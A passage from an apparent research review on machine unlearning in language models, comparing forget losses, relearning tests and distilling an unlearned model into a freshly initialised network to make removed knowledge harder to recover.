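Guessing would give 25%, so the last version left little knowledge for relearning to recover, and it barely reduced general ability. This loss stops pushing the model at a fixed point, much as a capped loss does. Relearning brought back almost all the forgotten knowledge when the loss was used in its basic form, but most of it did not return when the shared directions were excluded. This is good evidence that a bound on the loss need not prevent durable forgetting, and that where in the network the changes are made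 matters more. Xiao, Xu and colleagues did not test gradient difference this way, and no published relearning test seems to include capped cross-entropy.

Another option is to train a new network to copy the unlearned model's outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues did this with a model unlearned by gradient difference, starting the new network from random weights, and it relearned the forgotten material much more slowly than the unlearned model did. To reduce the computation, they also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights with random noise and then training it to reproduce its earlier outputs. At the strongest setting, this model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation.

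The new network also copies the unlearned model's mistakes, and the researchers found worse results when unlearning had damaged abilities the model was meant to keep. A capped forget loss might therefore suit this two-stage approach. The first stage would only have to suppress the answers without harming the rest of the model, because the new network's fresh weights would make relearning harder.
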